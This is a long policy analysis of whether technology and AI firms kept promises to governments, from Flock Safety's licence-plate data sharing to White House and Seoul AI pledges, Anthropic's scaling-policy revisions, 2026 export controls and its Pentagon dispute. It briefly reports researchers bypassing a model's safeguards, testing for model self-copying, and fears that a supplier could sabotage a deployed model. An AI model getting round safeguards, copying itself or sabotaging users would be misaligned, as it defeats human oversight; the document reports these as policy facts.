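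The withdrawal was not a breach, because Sidewalk Labs had not promised to build Quayside on whatever terms the agency eventually set. The conditions on construction and data would have taken effect only through later agreements, which the two sides never signed. The company had accepted some duties during the negotiations, such as the limit on lobbying, but no regulator or court found that it had broken them.

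It also differed from LinkNYC's shortfall. Toronto lost a possible development and the $20 million that Sidewalk Labs had offered for a research institute and an investment fund, but the public kept the land and no residents depended on the company's services. New York, with more than 1,700 kiosks on its pavements, could not risk losing its partner as Waterfront Toronto could.

### Travel data in Portland and streetlights in San Diego

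A public body may also need a firm's data to judge whether the firm's product works. Replica, which began inside Sidewalk Labs, used location data from mobile phones and other sources to model how people travel around a region. Metro, the regional government of Portland, Oregon, hired the company to help plan transport. The contract ended in 2021 amid a dispute over data that Metro required and Replica did not supply.

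Detailed data would help an agency check a model against real journeys, but would also make it easier to identify the people who took them. Public bodies should settle the level of detail before they sign, ideally by testing a sample. If the firm thinks the sample reveals too much, the agency will then learn this before it depends on the product. On the public record, the Portland case is a shortfall rather than a breach, since no court or auditor found that Replica had broken its contract.

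In San Diego, the city itself changed how it used the technology. In 2016 the city council approved a project to fit thousands of streetlights with energy-saving bulbs and sensors. Officials described the sensors, which included cameras, as a way to collect data on traffic, parking and the environment. Police began using the video in criminal investigations in 2018, and many residents learned only later that the streetlights could record video.

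Police said the footage helped them solve serious crimes, and it could also clear innocent people. But the council had not debated a police camera network when it approved the lights. After officers used the footage to investigate people at protests in 2020, the mayor cut off police access until the city had rules for surveillance technology.

San Diego itself chose the new use, so the case does not count against the supplier. Conditions that bind only the firm would not have prevented that choice. The council could have required its own approval for any new use and limited police access to the video until then. The city was more open in 2023, when the council approved a new network of 500 streetlight cameras explicitly for the police. They included licence-plate readers from Flock Safety.

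### Flock Safety's licence-plate cameras

Flock Safety sells cameras that record the licence plate, time and place of each passing car. A police department can search records from its own cameras and from those of other departments that share with it. Flock also offers searches across a whole state or the country. Sharing helps police follow a stolen car across city limits, but it can also give officers thousands of miles away access to a town's records.

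Some states restrict that access. California bars its police from sharing license plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, according to the state's attorney general. Since 2024, Illinois has prohibited sharing the data to enforce immigration law or investigate people who seek lawful abortions. Many cities have added their own limits.

In 2025 journalists, researchers and officials found that federal agencies had obtained local data in several ways:

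- Local officers ran searches for immigration agents, as the news site 404 Media reported in May.
- At least eight police agencies in Washington state shared their data directly with the US Border Patrol, University of Washington researchers found in October.
- Flock itself gave US Customs and Border Protection access to data from Illinois during a federal pilot, according to an audit that the Illinois Secretary of State, Alexi Giannoulias, announced in August.

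Flock says its customers own the data and decide who can see them. That is a fair defense when a police department chooses to share its records or a local officer searches on someone else's behalf, but it does not address the Illinois finding, which concerned access that Flock provided. Giannoulias said this access violated state law, so it counts as a breach by the company.

Flock paused its federal pilots that month. Its chief executive, Garrett Langley, admitted that the company had communicated poorly about them and had not created separate permissions for federal users. Flock then separated federal agencies from other users, so that a department would have to choose to share data with them. It also added a filter to block searches whose stated purpose, such as immigration enforcement, was illegal in the state that held the data.

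The separate category is the more useful change, because it lets a police department see which federal agencies can search its cameras. The filter depends on what an officer types, so someone who enters "investigation" as the reason for an immigration search could get past it. Requiring a case number would help, but only if someone outside the officer's department regularly compared a sample of searches with the case files.

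In January 2026, Santa Cruz, California, voted to end its contract with Flock. In early February, the police chief of nearby Mountain View turned off that city's Flock cameras after the department found that federal agencies had been able to search data from one of them for about three months in 2024. The department said Flock had enabled nationwide searches without the department's permission.

That finding came from a customer, so it does not by itself prove a breach by Flock. The department discovered the access more than a year after it had ended, which shows how long a broken limit can go unnoticed. Cities could require Flock to alert them within a day of any change to a sharing setting and to record who made it.

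## What AI companies pledged to governments and what they did

Santa Cruz could act on its doubts about Flock Safety by ending the contract. Many of the promises AI developers have made to governments are only public pledges, so there is no contract to end. AI companies made two of the best-known sets of pledges at the White House in 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

### The White House commitments

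Seven companies announced eight commitments at the White House in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The table gives examples from each commitment, based on the wording quoted by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

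| Commitment | Examples of what companies promised |
|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | Use outside experts, and test for risks such as help with weapons or a model copying itself |
| Sharing information | Join a forum on safety standards, and work towards telling companies and governments about dangerous capabilities |
| Security of model weights | Limit access to staff who need it, and watch for insider threats |
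| Reports from outsiders | Offer bounties, contests or prizes for finding weaknesses |
| Labelling AI content | Develop watermarks or other markers for AI-made audio and images |
| Public reporting | Publish each model's abilities, limitations and safety tests |
| Research on risks to society | Empower safety teams, advance privacy and protect children |
| Society's greatest challenges | Support work on problems such as climate change and cancer detection |

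Some of these promises, such as offering a bounty, were specific enough to test, but "protecting children" could mean almost anything. Even the clearer promises rarely set an amount, so a company could satisfy the one on outside red-teaming by hiring two experts for a day or 200 for a month.

The July text was also narrow in scope, covering only models more powerful than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company that had not built such a model could argue that most of its promises had not yet taken effect. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

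The companies received no permit or contract in return for their commitments, but they got public credit and a part in shaping later rules, while deciding for themselves how to comply. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* reports that President Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete", and that an Amazon executive later said they had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers. A company that ignored a pledge risked little more than bad publicity if somebody noticed.

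### How researchers scored the companies

Wang and colleagues carried out the most thorough check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a phrase in the original text. They collected what the 16 companies had published by 31 December 2024 about their own work, partly with an AI search tool, and left out leaks, news reports and outside analysis.

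Two of the researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest. A company's overall score is the share of the 30 possible points it earned.

One indicator is based on the promise to limit access to model weights "to those whose job function requires it". OpenAI earned the point because it had described an internal service that controls access to sensitive resources, including weights. Cohere got zero because it had said only that it limited access to its cloud infrastructure. Anthropic also got zero because it had discussed tools for managing access in its policy but had not specifically said that it restricted access to the weights.

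Anthropic scored zero on limiting who can access its model weights because of what it had written down, but it very probably does limit access. On a related indicator, the researchers gave it a point for protecting the weights with measures such as two-party controls, which stop one person from acting alone.

### What they found

Wang and colleagues reported an average score of 52% in the published version of their study. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest with 13%.

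The companies did worst on securing model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The researchers' detailed tables show a higher average of 23%, with ten companies at zero, because they give full marks by default to Palantir, which does not develop frontier models as far as the researchers know.

Companies scored highest on labelling AI content, averaging 92%, but half of them got full marks by default because their main models did not produce audio or images. Removing all default points, including these, would lower the overall average only slightly, to about 50%.

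Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, through their 2024 agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI.

### Why a low score may not mean a broken promise

The researchers gave companies no credit when they disclosed nothing, although only the commitment on public reporting required them to publish anything. A company could have kept its other promises in private and still scored zero on them. This matters most for security, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. The 17% is therefore weak evidence of how well companies protected their models.

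Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that companies could disclose more without harming themselves. At least one company met each security indicator, so some disclosure is possible. For example, a company could say that it runs an insider-threat programme without explaining how the programme works.

Public documents can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI received full marks for red-teaming. But Transformer cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o, released in 2024, in one week. A whistleblower told the Post, "We basically failed at the process." The researchers based OpenAI's points on a later model, so both accounts can be true, but a yes-or-no score doesn't show whether a test was careful or rushed.

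The sources also disagree about whether OpenAI's bounty programme covered problems with its models. The researchers gave OpenAI a point for including them, citing its 2023 announcement, but Transformer reported in 2024 that the programme excluded them. Without that point, OpenAI would have tied with Anthropic.

The 52% is best read as the share of promises that an outsider could confirm at the end of 2024. The true compliance rate could be higher or lower. Even a perfect score would not show that the pledges changed what companies did, since many would have tested their models and published results anyway. Because the findings came from researchers, a score of zero does not count as a breach.

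### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Extra time probably explains little of the gap, because both groups had more than 15 months before the cut-off. Apple had only about five months, which makes its 13% less damning.

The type of company probably mattered more than when it signed. Inflection signed in July but scored 37%, much like the later signatories. The other six July signatories all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI, and had the six highest scores, averaging 74%. The remaining ten companies averaged 41%.

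Membership in the forum earned companies up to two points, because the researchers counted it as a way of sharing information. That explains at most seven percentage points of the roughly 33-point gap between the groups. The members also had large safety teams and frontier models to report on, whereas some of the others mainly sold services built on AI, and a promise to guard model weights means little for a company without valuable weights.

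### The Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks

In May 2024, Britain and South Korea announced a second set of pledges at the AI Seoul Summit. Nine of the 16 signatories had also made the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI, Mistral AI, G42, the Technology Innovation Institute, Naver, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai, so the pledges now covered companies in Europe, the Middle East and Asia. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

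The companies promised to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would measure their models' risks, as Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported. The deadline was the next summit, in France in February 2025. This promise was easier to test than most of the White House commitments, because anyone can check whether a company published a document on time.

Companies have only partly kept that promise. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic and 11 other companies had adopted such frameworks by March 2026. If that count is complete, at least four of the original 16 signatories had no framework more than a year after the deadline. The number is higher if any of the 12 signed later or not at all.

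The Seoul pledge may not have caused all 12 frameworks. Anthropic published its own in September 2023, eight months before the pledge, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a few months. The pledge probably had more influence on companies that had not already planned to publish a framework. Since then, California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks from frontier developers, so for many companies the promise is no longer purely voluntary.

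At the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. If the report was right, those three had fallen short of the agreement at that point, though they may have provided access later.

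Beyond publication, the Seoul pledge committed companies to set thresholds for severe risks and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company writes its own framework and can change it.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, defined levels of dangerous capability, such as the ability to help people make biological weapons, and the safeguards each level required. If Anthropic's models advanced faster than its safeguards, the company would pause development or delay release.

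The first version of the commitment allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for global catastrophe. In October 2024 the company broadened this exception, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, a dangerous level without equivalent protection. In that case Anthropic would admit the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

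On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the commitment. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. Stronger measures, such as defending model weights against the most capable states, are now largely recommendations for the industry, and the company writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

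The old policy required Anthropic to hold back unless a rival went ahead. Under the new policy, Anthropic must hold back only if its rivals also do or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change:

- **Competition:** if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", Futurism reported.
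- **Unclear thresholds:** Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and by the time longer laboratory studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- **Politics:** Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
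- **Feasibility:** one company might be unable to meet the highest security standards without help from governments.

Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to recognise danger, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This is a strong argument against leaving that decision to the company, but a weaker one for dropping the pause, since an independent body could judge the thresholds instead.

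The argument about competition is also reasonable, but Anthropic already had rivals in 2023. It could have foreseen that they might not follow its lead, and made the condition much more prominent from the start.

In place of the pause, Anthropic introduced a public list of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and regular reports on the overall risk of its models. One goal was to build an internal system that could get past its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as well as the outsiders in its bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

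That goal was much more specific than "advance AI safety research", one of the White House promises. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. Williams and Freund describe the company as "grading its own homework", although they came to see the new policy as more honest than leaving in place a promise it would not follow. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without publishing more in return.

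### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned it might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones. But he concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get the impression that the company was, in his words, "binding ourselves to the mast".

Anthropic's own staff helped create that impression. When a critic complained that the policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this exchange in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, along with Oliver Habryka, a prominent critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound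 them.

Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, in some cases when deciding whether to support the company. He does not think it should have kept the old policy regardless of the consequences, and he credits it with announcing the change openly. Habryka likewise calls the old policy unworkable but thinks Anthropic should be held accountable for abandoning it. Both positions are consistent, because a company can be at fault for making a promise that it is later right to abandon.

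The policy allowed revisions, so the change was not a breach. It was not a renegotiation either, because Anthropic needed no one else's consent. CityBridge, by contrast, needed the city's consent when it wanted lower targets for its kiosks in New York.

Anthropic did go back on a promise, though, in the ordinary sense of the word. It presented the pause as a commitment, benefited from the trust this earned, and withdrew it before a pause could do the company much harm. The exception for reckless rivals makes this less serious, but it does not cover the new policy, which lets Anthropic be the first to reach a dangerous level. Revisions that weaken a pledge, like renegotiations, should therefore be counted separately.

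Anthropic made the Seoul pledge to governments. Removing the pause from its own policy did not by itself violate that pledge. But under the new policy, the company could release a model even after publishing a report that judged the model's risks unacceptable, which would be very hard to reconcile with the pledge.

By 8 July, less than five months after removing the pause commitment, Anthropic had issued four more versions of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). To check whether the company has kept its word, an outsider must first work out which version applied at the time. Anthropic makes this easier by publishing the old versions with the changes marked.

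Anthropic has since slowed down without a commitment that required it to. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model and said it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models so that its safety measures could catch up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

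The six-week delay counts against the most cynical reading of February's change, that Anthropic would never again slow down for safety. Mowshowitz had promised to publicly admit he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. Six weeks is probably too short to settle the matter. Anthropic also chose the length of the delay and will itself decide whether its progress is good enough to end it.

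## Frontier AI releases and contracts on government terms

Anthropic chose its own delay in November 2026, but in June the US government had forced two of the company's newest models offline. The government lifted the last restrictions only after Anthropic made three commitments. It said it could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke those commitments, a threat that the White House and Seoul pledges did not carry.

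### Thirty days of early access

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on testing powerful models before release. The text, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns cyber capabilities, such as a model's skill at finding weaknesses in software. Officials had 60 days to design a voluntary system with these steps:

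1. Government agencies develop a classified test of how capable a model is at cyber tasks.
2. A developer asks whether its new model is powerful enough to be a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides.
3. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

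Tom's Hardware reported that an earlier draft allowed 90 days. The signed order does not allow any of this to be read as a mandatory licence, and it gives nobody a right to sue. A developer that refused to take part would break no condition, and a company could not use the order to challenge a review that overran.

Before the order, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute, had continued the federal testing that OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to in 2024. The order put the NSA's director in charge of deciding which models mattered most.

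### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June, before officials had designed the new system. Fable 5 was for general use and has strong safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards, which let them use it to find software flaws. Politico reported that the administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily and that Amodei resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

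On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees in the United States, access to either model. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

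The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that tells one company it needs a licence for certain exports. Officials have often sent such letters to firms that sell chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated using a model over the internet as an export. The department's published advice, which companies had relied on since 2009, generally indicated that such use was not an export.

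Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls in two steps. On 26 June he let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Bove put at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5, which had stayed offline, returned to the public the next day.

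This resembled staged permission, because access widened as the department became satisfied with Anthropic's fixes. But nobody outside the talks knew what tests the company had to pass to reach the next stage.

The government had serious reasons to act quickly. Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software weaknesses better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. If someone could unlock the same abilities in Fable 5, anyone with an account might have been able to use them. Axios reported that the administration also said Anthropic had failed to take Amazon's warning seriously.

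Anthropic disputes that the flaw was so dangerous. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says many weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same weaknesses, and that the flaw exposed none of Mythos's special abilities. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. If they were right, removing Fable 5 did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model.

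But officials could not be sure of this on the first day, and a short pause gave them time to find out. Their uncertainty is a much better reason for the pause than for keeping the terms of the models' return secret.

The June controls were not a penalty for breaking a condition. No one has identified a condition that Anthropic violated by releasing the models, and the early-access system, which would be voluntary, did not exist yet. The conditions came after the controls, as part of what was required to get Fable 5 back.

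### The commitments behind the models' return

Lutnick's letter of 30 June named three commitments by Anthropic, according to Spencer Fane's summary. The company would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols and standards for releasing its models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic published a longer list of its own the same day.

Both lists leave a lot unspecified. The table shows what a breach of each promise would probably look like and who could notice it.

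| Made in | Commitment | What would probably count as a breach | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letter | Find and fix security risks | Leaving a serious known flaw open | Anthropic, or outsiders who find the same flaw |
| Lutnick's letter | Work on protocols and standards for releases | Refusing to take part | Commerce officials |
| Lutnick's letter | Report malicious activity | Discovering an attack and telling no one in government | Usually only Anthropic |
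| Anthropic's list | Give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards | Releasing such a model without letting them test it | The government's testers |
| Anthropic's list | Quickly share significant safeguard failures and new fixes | Hiding a failure or reporting it late | Anthropic and whoever found the failure |
| Anthropic's list | Provide staff and computing power for joint research | Providing neither | The agencies involved |
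| Anthropic's list | Work towards a shared voluntary standard | Abandoning the work | Officials and other companies |

The promise to report malicious activity is the hardest to check. Suppose Anthropic discovered that a criminal group had used Claude to probe a hospital's network. If the company closed the accounts and told no one, officials would probably find out only if the hospital reported an attack and investigators traced it to Claude. The wording also allows honest disagreement about what to report, because millions of people use Claude and some will try something malicious every day. Officials would need to say how serious an incident must be before Anthropic has to report it.

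Early access is easier to check because government testers know whether they received a model, and everyone can see when it goes on sale. But Anthropic promised access only to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, and it did not say who would decide which models qualify. It also set no minimum number of days between access and release, so it could provide a model two days before release and say it had kept its promise.

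The most precise promise is a small part of the commitment to share information. Anthropic said it would give the government its threat reports before publishing them. An official could check this by comparing the date the government received a report with the date Anthropic published it.

If either of the other promises came to nothing, that would be a shortfall, but officials would struggle to identify a breach. Anthropic offered a "significant" amount of computing power without giving a figure, and a company can work towards a standard for years without agreeing to one.

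### The threat to bring back the controls

Anthropic's own list is a public pledge. The three commitments in Lutnick's letter are closer to permit conditions, because he said Commerce could reconsider the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic would have a lot to lose because it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove points out that the risk of a shutdown could interfere with the sale.

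But the first half of that clause weakens the second, because Commerce can act if circumstances change, without showing that Anthropic broke a promise. The company could keep every commitment and still lose its models, so it has less reason to honor those commitments and more reason to stay on good terms with officials.

Spencer Fane notes that Lutnick also set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised Anthropic no notice, hearing or appeal. The detailed terms of the commitments are also secret. California's DMV had similarly broad power over Cruise, but had to publish its rules, and the public could read its reasons for suspending the company.

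The threat also depends on untested law. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Congress has considered a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access to technology, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the department may not have that power now. If a court ruled that it doesn't, Lutnick's commitments would lose much of their force and be more like ordinary pledges.

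### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI accepted a restriction without a formal order. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, it announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, began his announcement with "Bad news". OpenAI said it had shown officials the model's capabilities and was limiting the launch at their request.

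The government approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. As far as the public record shows, OpenAI did what officials had asked and waited for their permission. The wait lasted 12 days, and the company said such reviews were not sustainable, Axios reported.

The restriction went beyond the June order. The order describes how officials could examine a model and help choose its first users, but it does not let them decide when everyone else gets access.

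It is unclear how voluntary OpenAI's limited release was. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose two models and did not need a letter of its own to cooperate. The timing makes this plausible, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to cooperate. It called the limited release the "strongest path" to making the model widely available within weeks, and the model did become widely available in that time.

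OpenAI's compliance shows little about how it would behave if the restriction were expensive or hard to check. The delay was short, and officials had the list of approved users. Customers not on the list would soon have noticed if their competitors had the model.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for early access by the 1 August deadline. It refused to say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). The document was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers.

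Keeping the tests themselves secret is easy to defend, because a published list of the hacking tasks would help developers train their models for the test and might help attackers. But that doesn't explain why the rest of the framework must be secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) points out that the technical thresholds at which a product needs an export licence, such as the strength of its encryption, have long been public, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

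De Mooy accepts that governments should review powerful models before release, but wants clear limits on the process. For example, a model should go on sale automatically when the review period ends, unless officials cite a specific legal power to stop it. De Mooy also wants companies to receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another agency.

The framework's secrecy also makes it harder to find out whether developers keep their conditions. If OpenAI or Google ignored part of it, outsiders would not know the rule existed. They would also find it harder to learn the test results, because the administration reportedly told CAISI in June to stop publishing its assessments of models.

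The Center for American Progress calls the arrangement a licensing system in all but name. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a rival's, and that the president's family might have invested in the rival. It offers no evidence that this has happened. It also accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the government's action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It mainly calls for Congress to set the rules.

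### Lutnick's verdict on Anthropic

On 1 September a reporter asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied, according to Axios' *Lutnick*. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side."

Lutnick's public praise of Anthropic is the closest official statement on the public record to a finding that the company kept its commitments. He could have brought back the controls, and many people in his department dealt with the company. He probably would not have praised Anthropic publicly if officials had caught it in a serious breach that summer.

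But the remark proves little beyond that. Lutnick did not say which requests he meant or how anyone had checked them, and only two months had passed since the letter. Officials could not have known about malicious activity that Anthropic had failed to report. Lutnick had also negotiated the deal himself, so he had an interest in calling it a success.

Anthropic's relations with the administration had also changed. Tom Brown, a co-founder, had taken over much of the company's contact with the administration and had spoken with Lutnick several times. The day after the interview, Lutnick introduced Brown to a meeting of G20 ministers, where Brown praised one of Trump's posts about data centres. "Back on the right side" could therefore mean that Anthropic has kept its security promises, or only that it has stopped arguing with the president.

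The remark is therefore good evidence that Commerce had not announced or acted on a breach by September, but it only weakly supports the claim that Anthropic had kept all three commitments. Even a short official list of the models testers had received, with dates, would have been more useful.

### Anthropic's conditions for the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic set the conditions. The US military began using Claude Gov, a special version of Anthropic's model, in March 2025, and that July the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic let the military use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California,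 describes these terms and the events that followed.

Anthropic had almost no way to check whether the Pentagon kept to the agreed terms. It could not see what officers typed into Claude or how they used the answers, and it could not change or switch off a model once the military had it. Claude Gov recorded scores for risky requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Much like a hospital that has handed its records to a technology firm, the company would probably have learned of a breach only through a leak or from a contractor.

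In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked for new terms that would let it put Claude to "all lawful uses". In January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It said that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets without human control, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with data about Americans.

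On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed on 3 March.

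Nobody has found that either side breached the two restrictions. The Pentagon tried to renegotiate them, as a customer is entitled to do. The talks failed, and the legal dispute is about what the government did next.

### The government's case and the critics'

The Pentagon makes a strong argument that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the military fights, within the law, and that a supplier should not have a veto. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic said at a December 2025 meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an attack. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the military must be able to rely on a critical supplier for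 every lawful use.

That argument supports buying from another company, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. Officials needed a different argument to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michael wrote that the military would be running a "black box controlled by a hostile party", and that Anthropic could disable or alter it during an operation.

There was little evidence for this. Anthropic cannot access a model after delivering it, and the government later stopped emphasizing that danger. It argued instead that the company might sabotage a future version, but the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version before using it. The government also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

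Tests could still miss a carefully hidden flaw, so the Pentagon's worry about future versions has some basis. But it applies to every AI supplier, and officials singled out the one that had publicly disagreed with them.

### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had acted under two different laws, so Anthropic had to fight in two courts.

| | California | Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court | Federal appeals court |
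| Main law at issue | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on the security of federal supply chains |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She also ruled that the designation did not meet the requirements of the 2010 law, which covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems. Lin noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it had no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

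The appeals court in Washington reached a different conclusion about the second designation. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing the continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job and that Hegseth had stayed within the law and the Constitution. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.

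The technology trade association CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the ruling for broadening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors unsure where they stand. CCIA had supported Anthropic in the case, so it is not neutral, but the uncertainty is real because many companies limit how customers may use their products and now do not know which limits the Pentagon might treat as a threat.

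Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant the request, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings in favour of the executive. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the California ruling rejects the much wider ban on agencies and contractors.

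### OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon

Within about a day of Anthropic's exclusion, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply AI for the military's classified systems. In a leaked memo, Amodei told staff that the "safety layer" in that agreement was "safety theater".

Amodei was writing about a rival that had just won business his company had lost, so his judgement may be biased. A safety layer that automatically blocks forbidden requests could in principle do more than Anthropic's restrictions did, because OpenAI would not have to trust officers to follow a contract it cannot monitor. But the layer would have to recognise forbidden uses, which is hard when an officer breaks a surveillance project into many ordinary-looking questions. If the Pentagon can switch the layer off, OpenAI's limits are no easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. If only OpenAI can change the settings, the Pentagon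 has given it more control than Anthropic ever had over Claude Gov.

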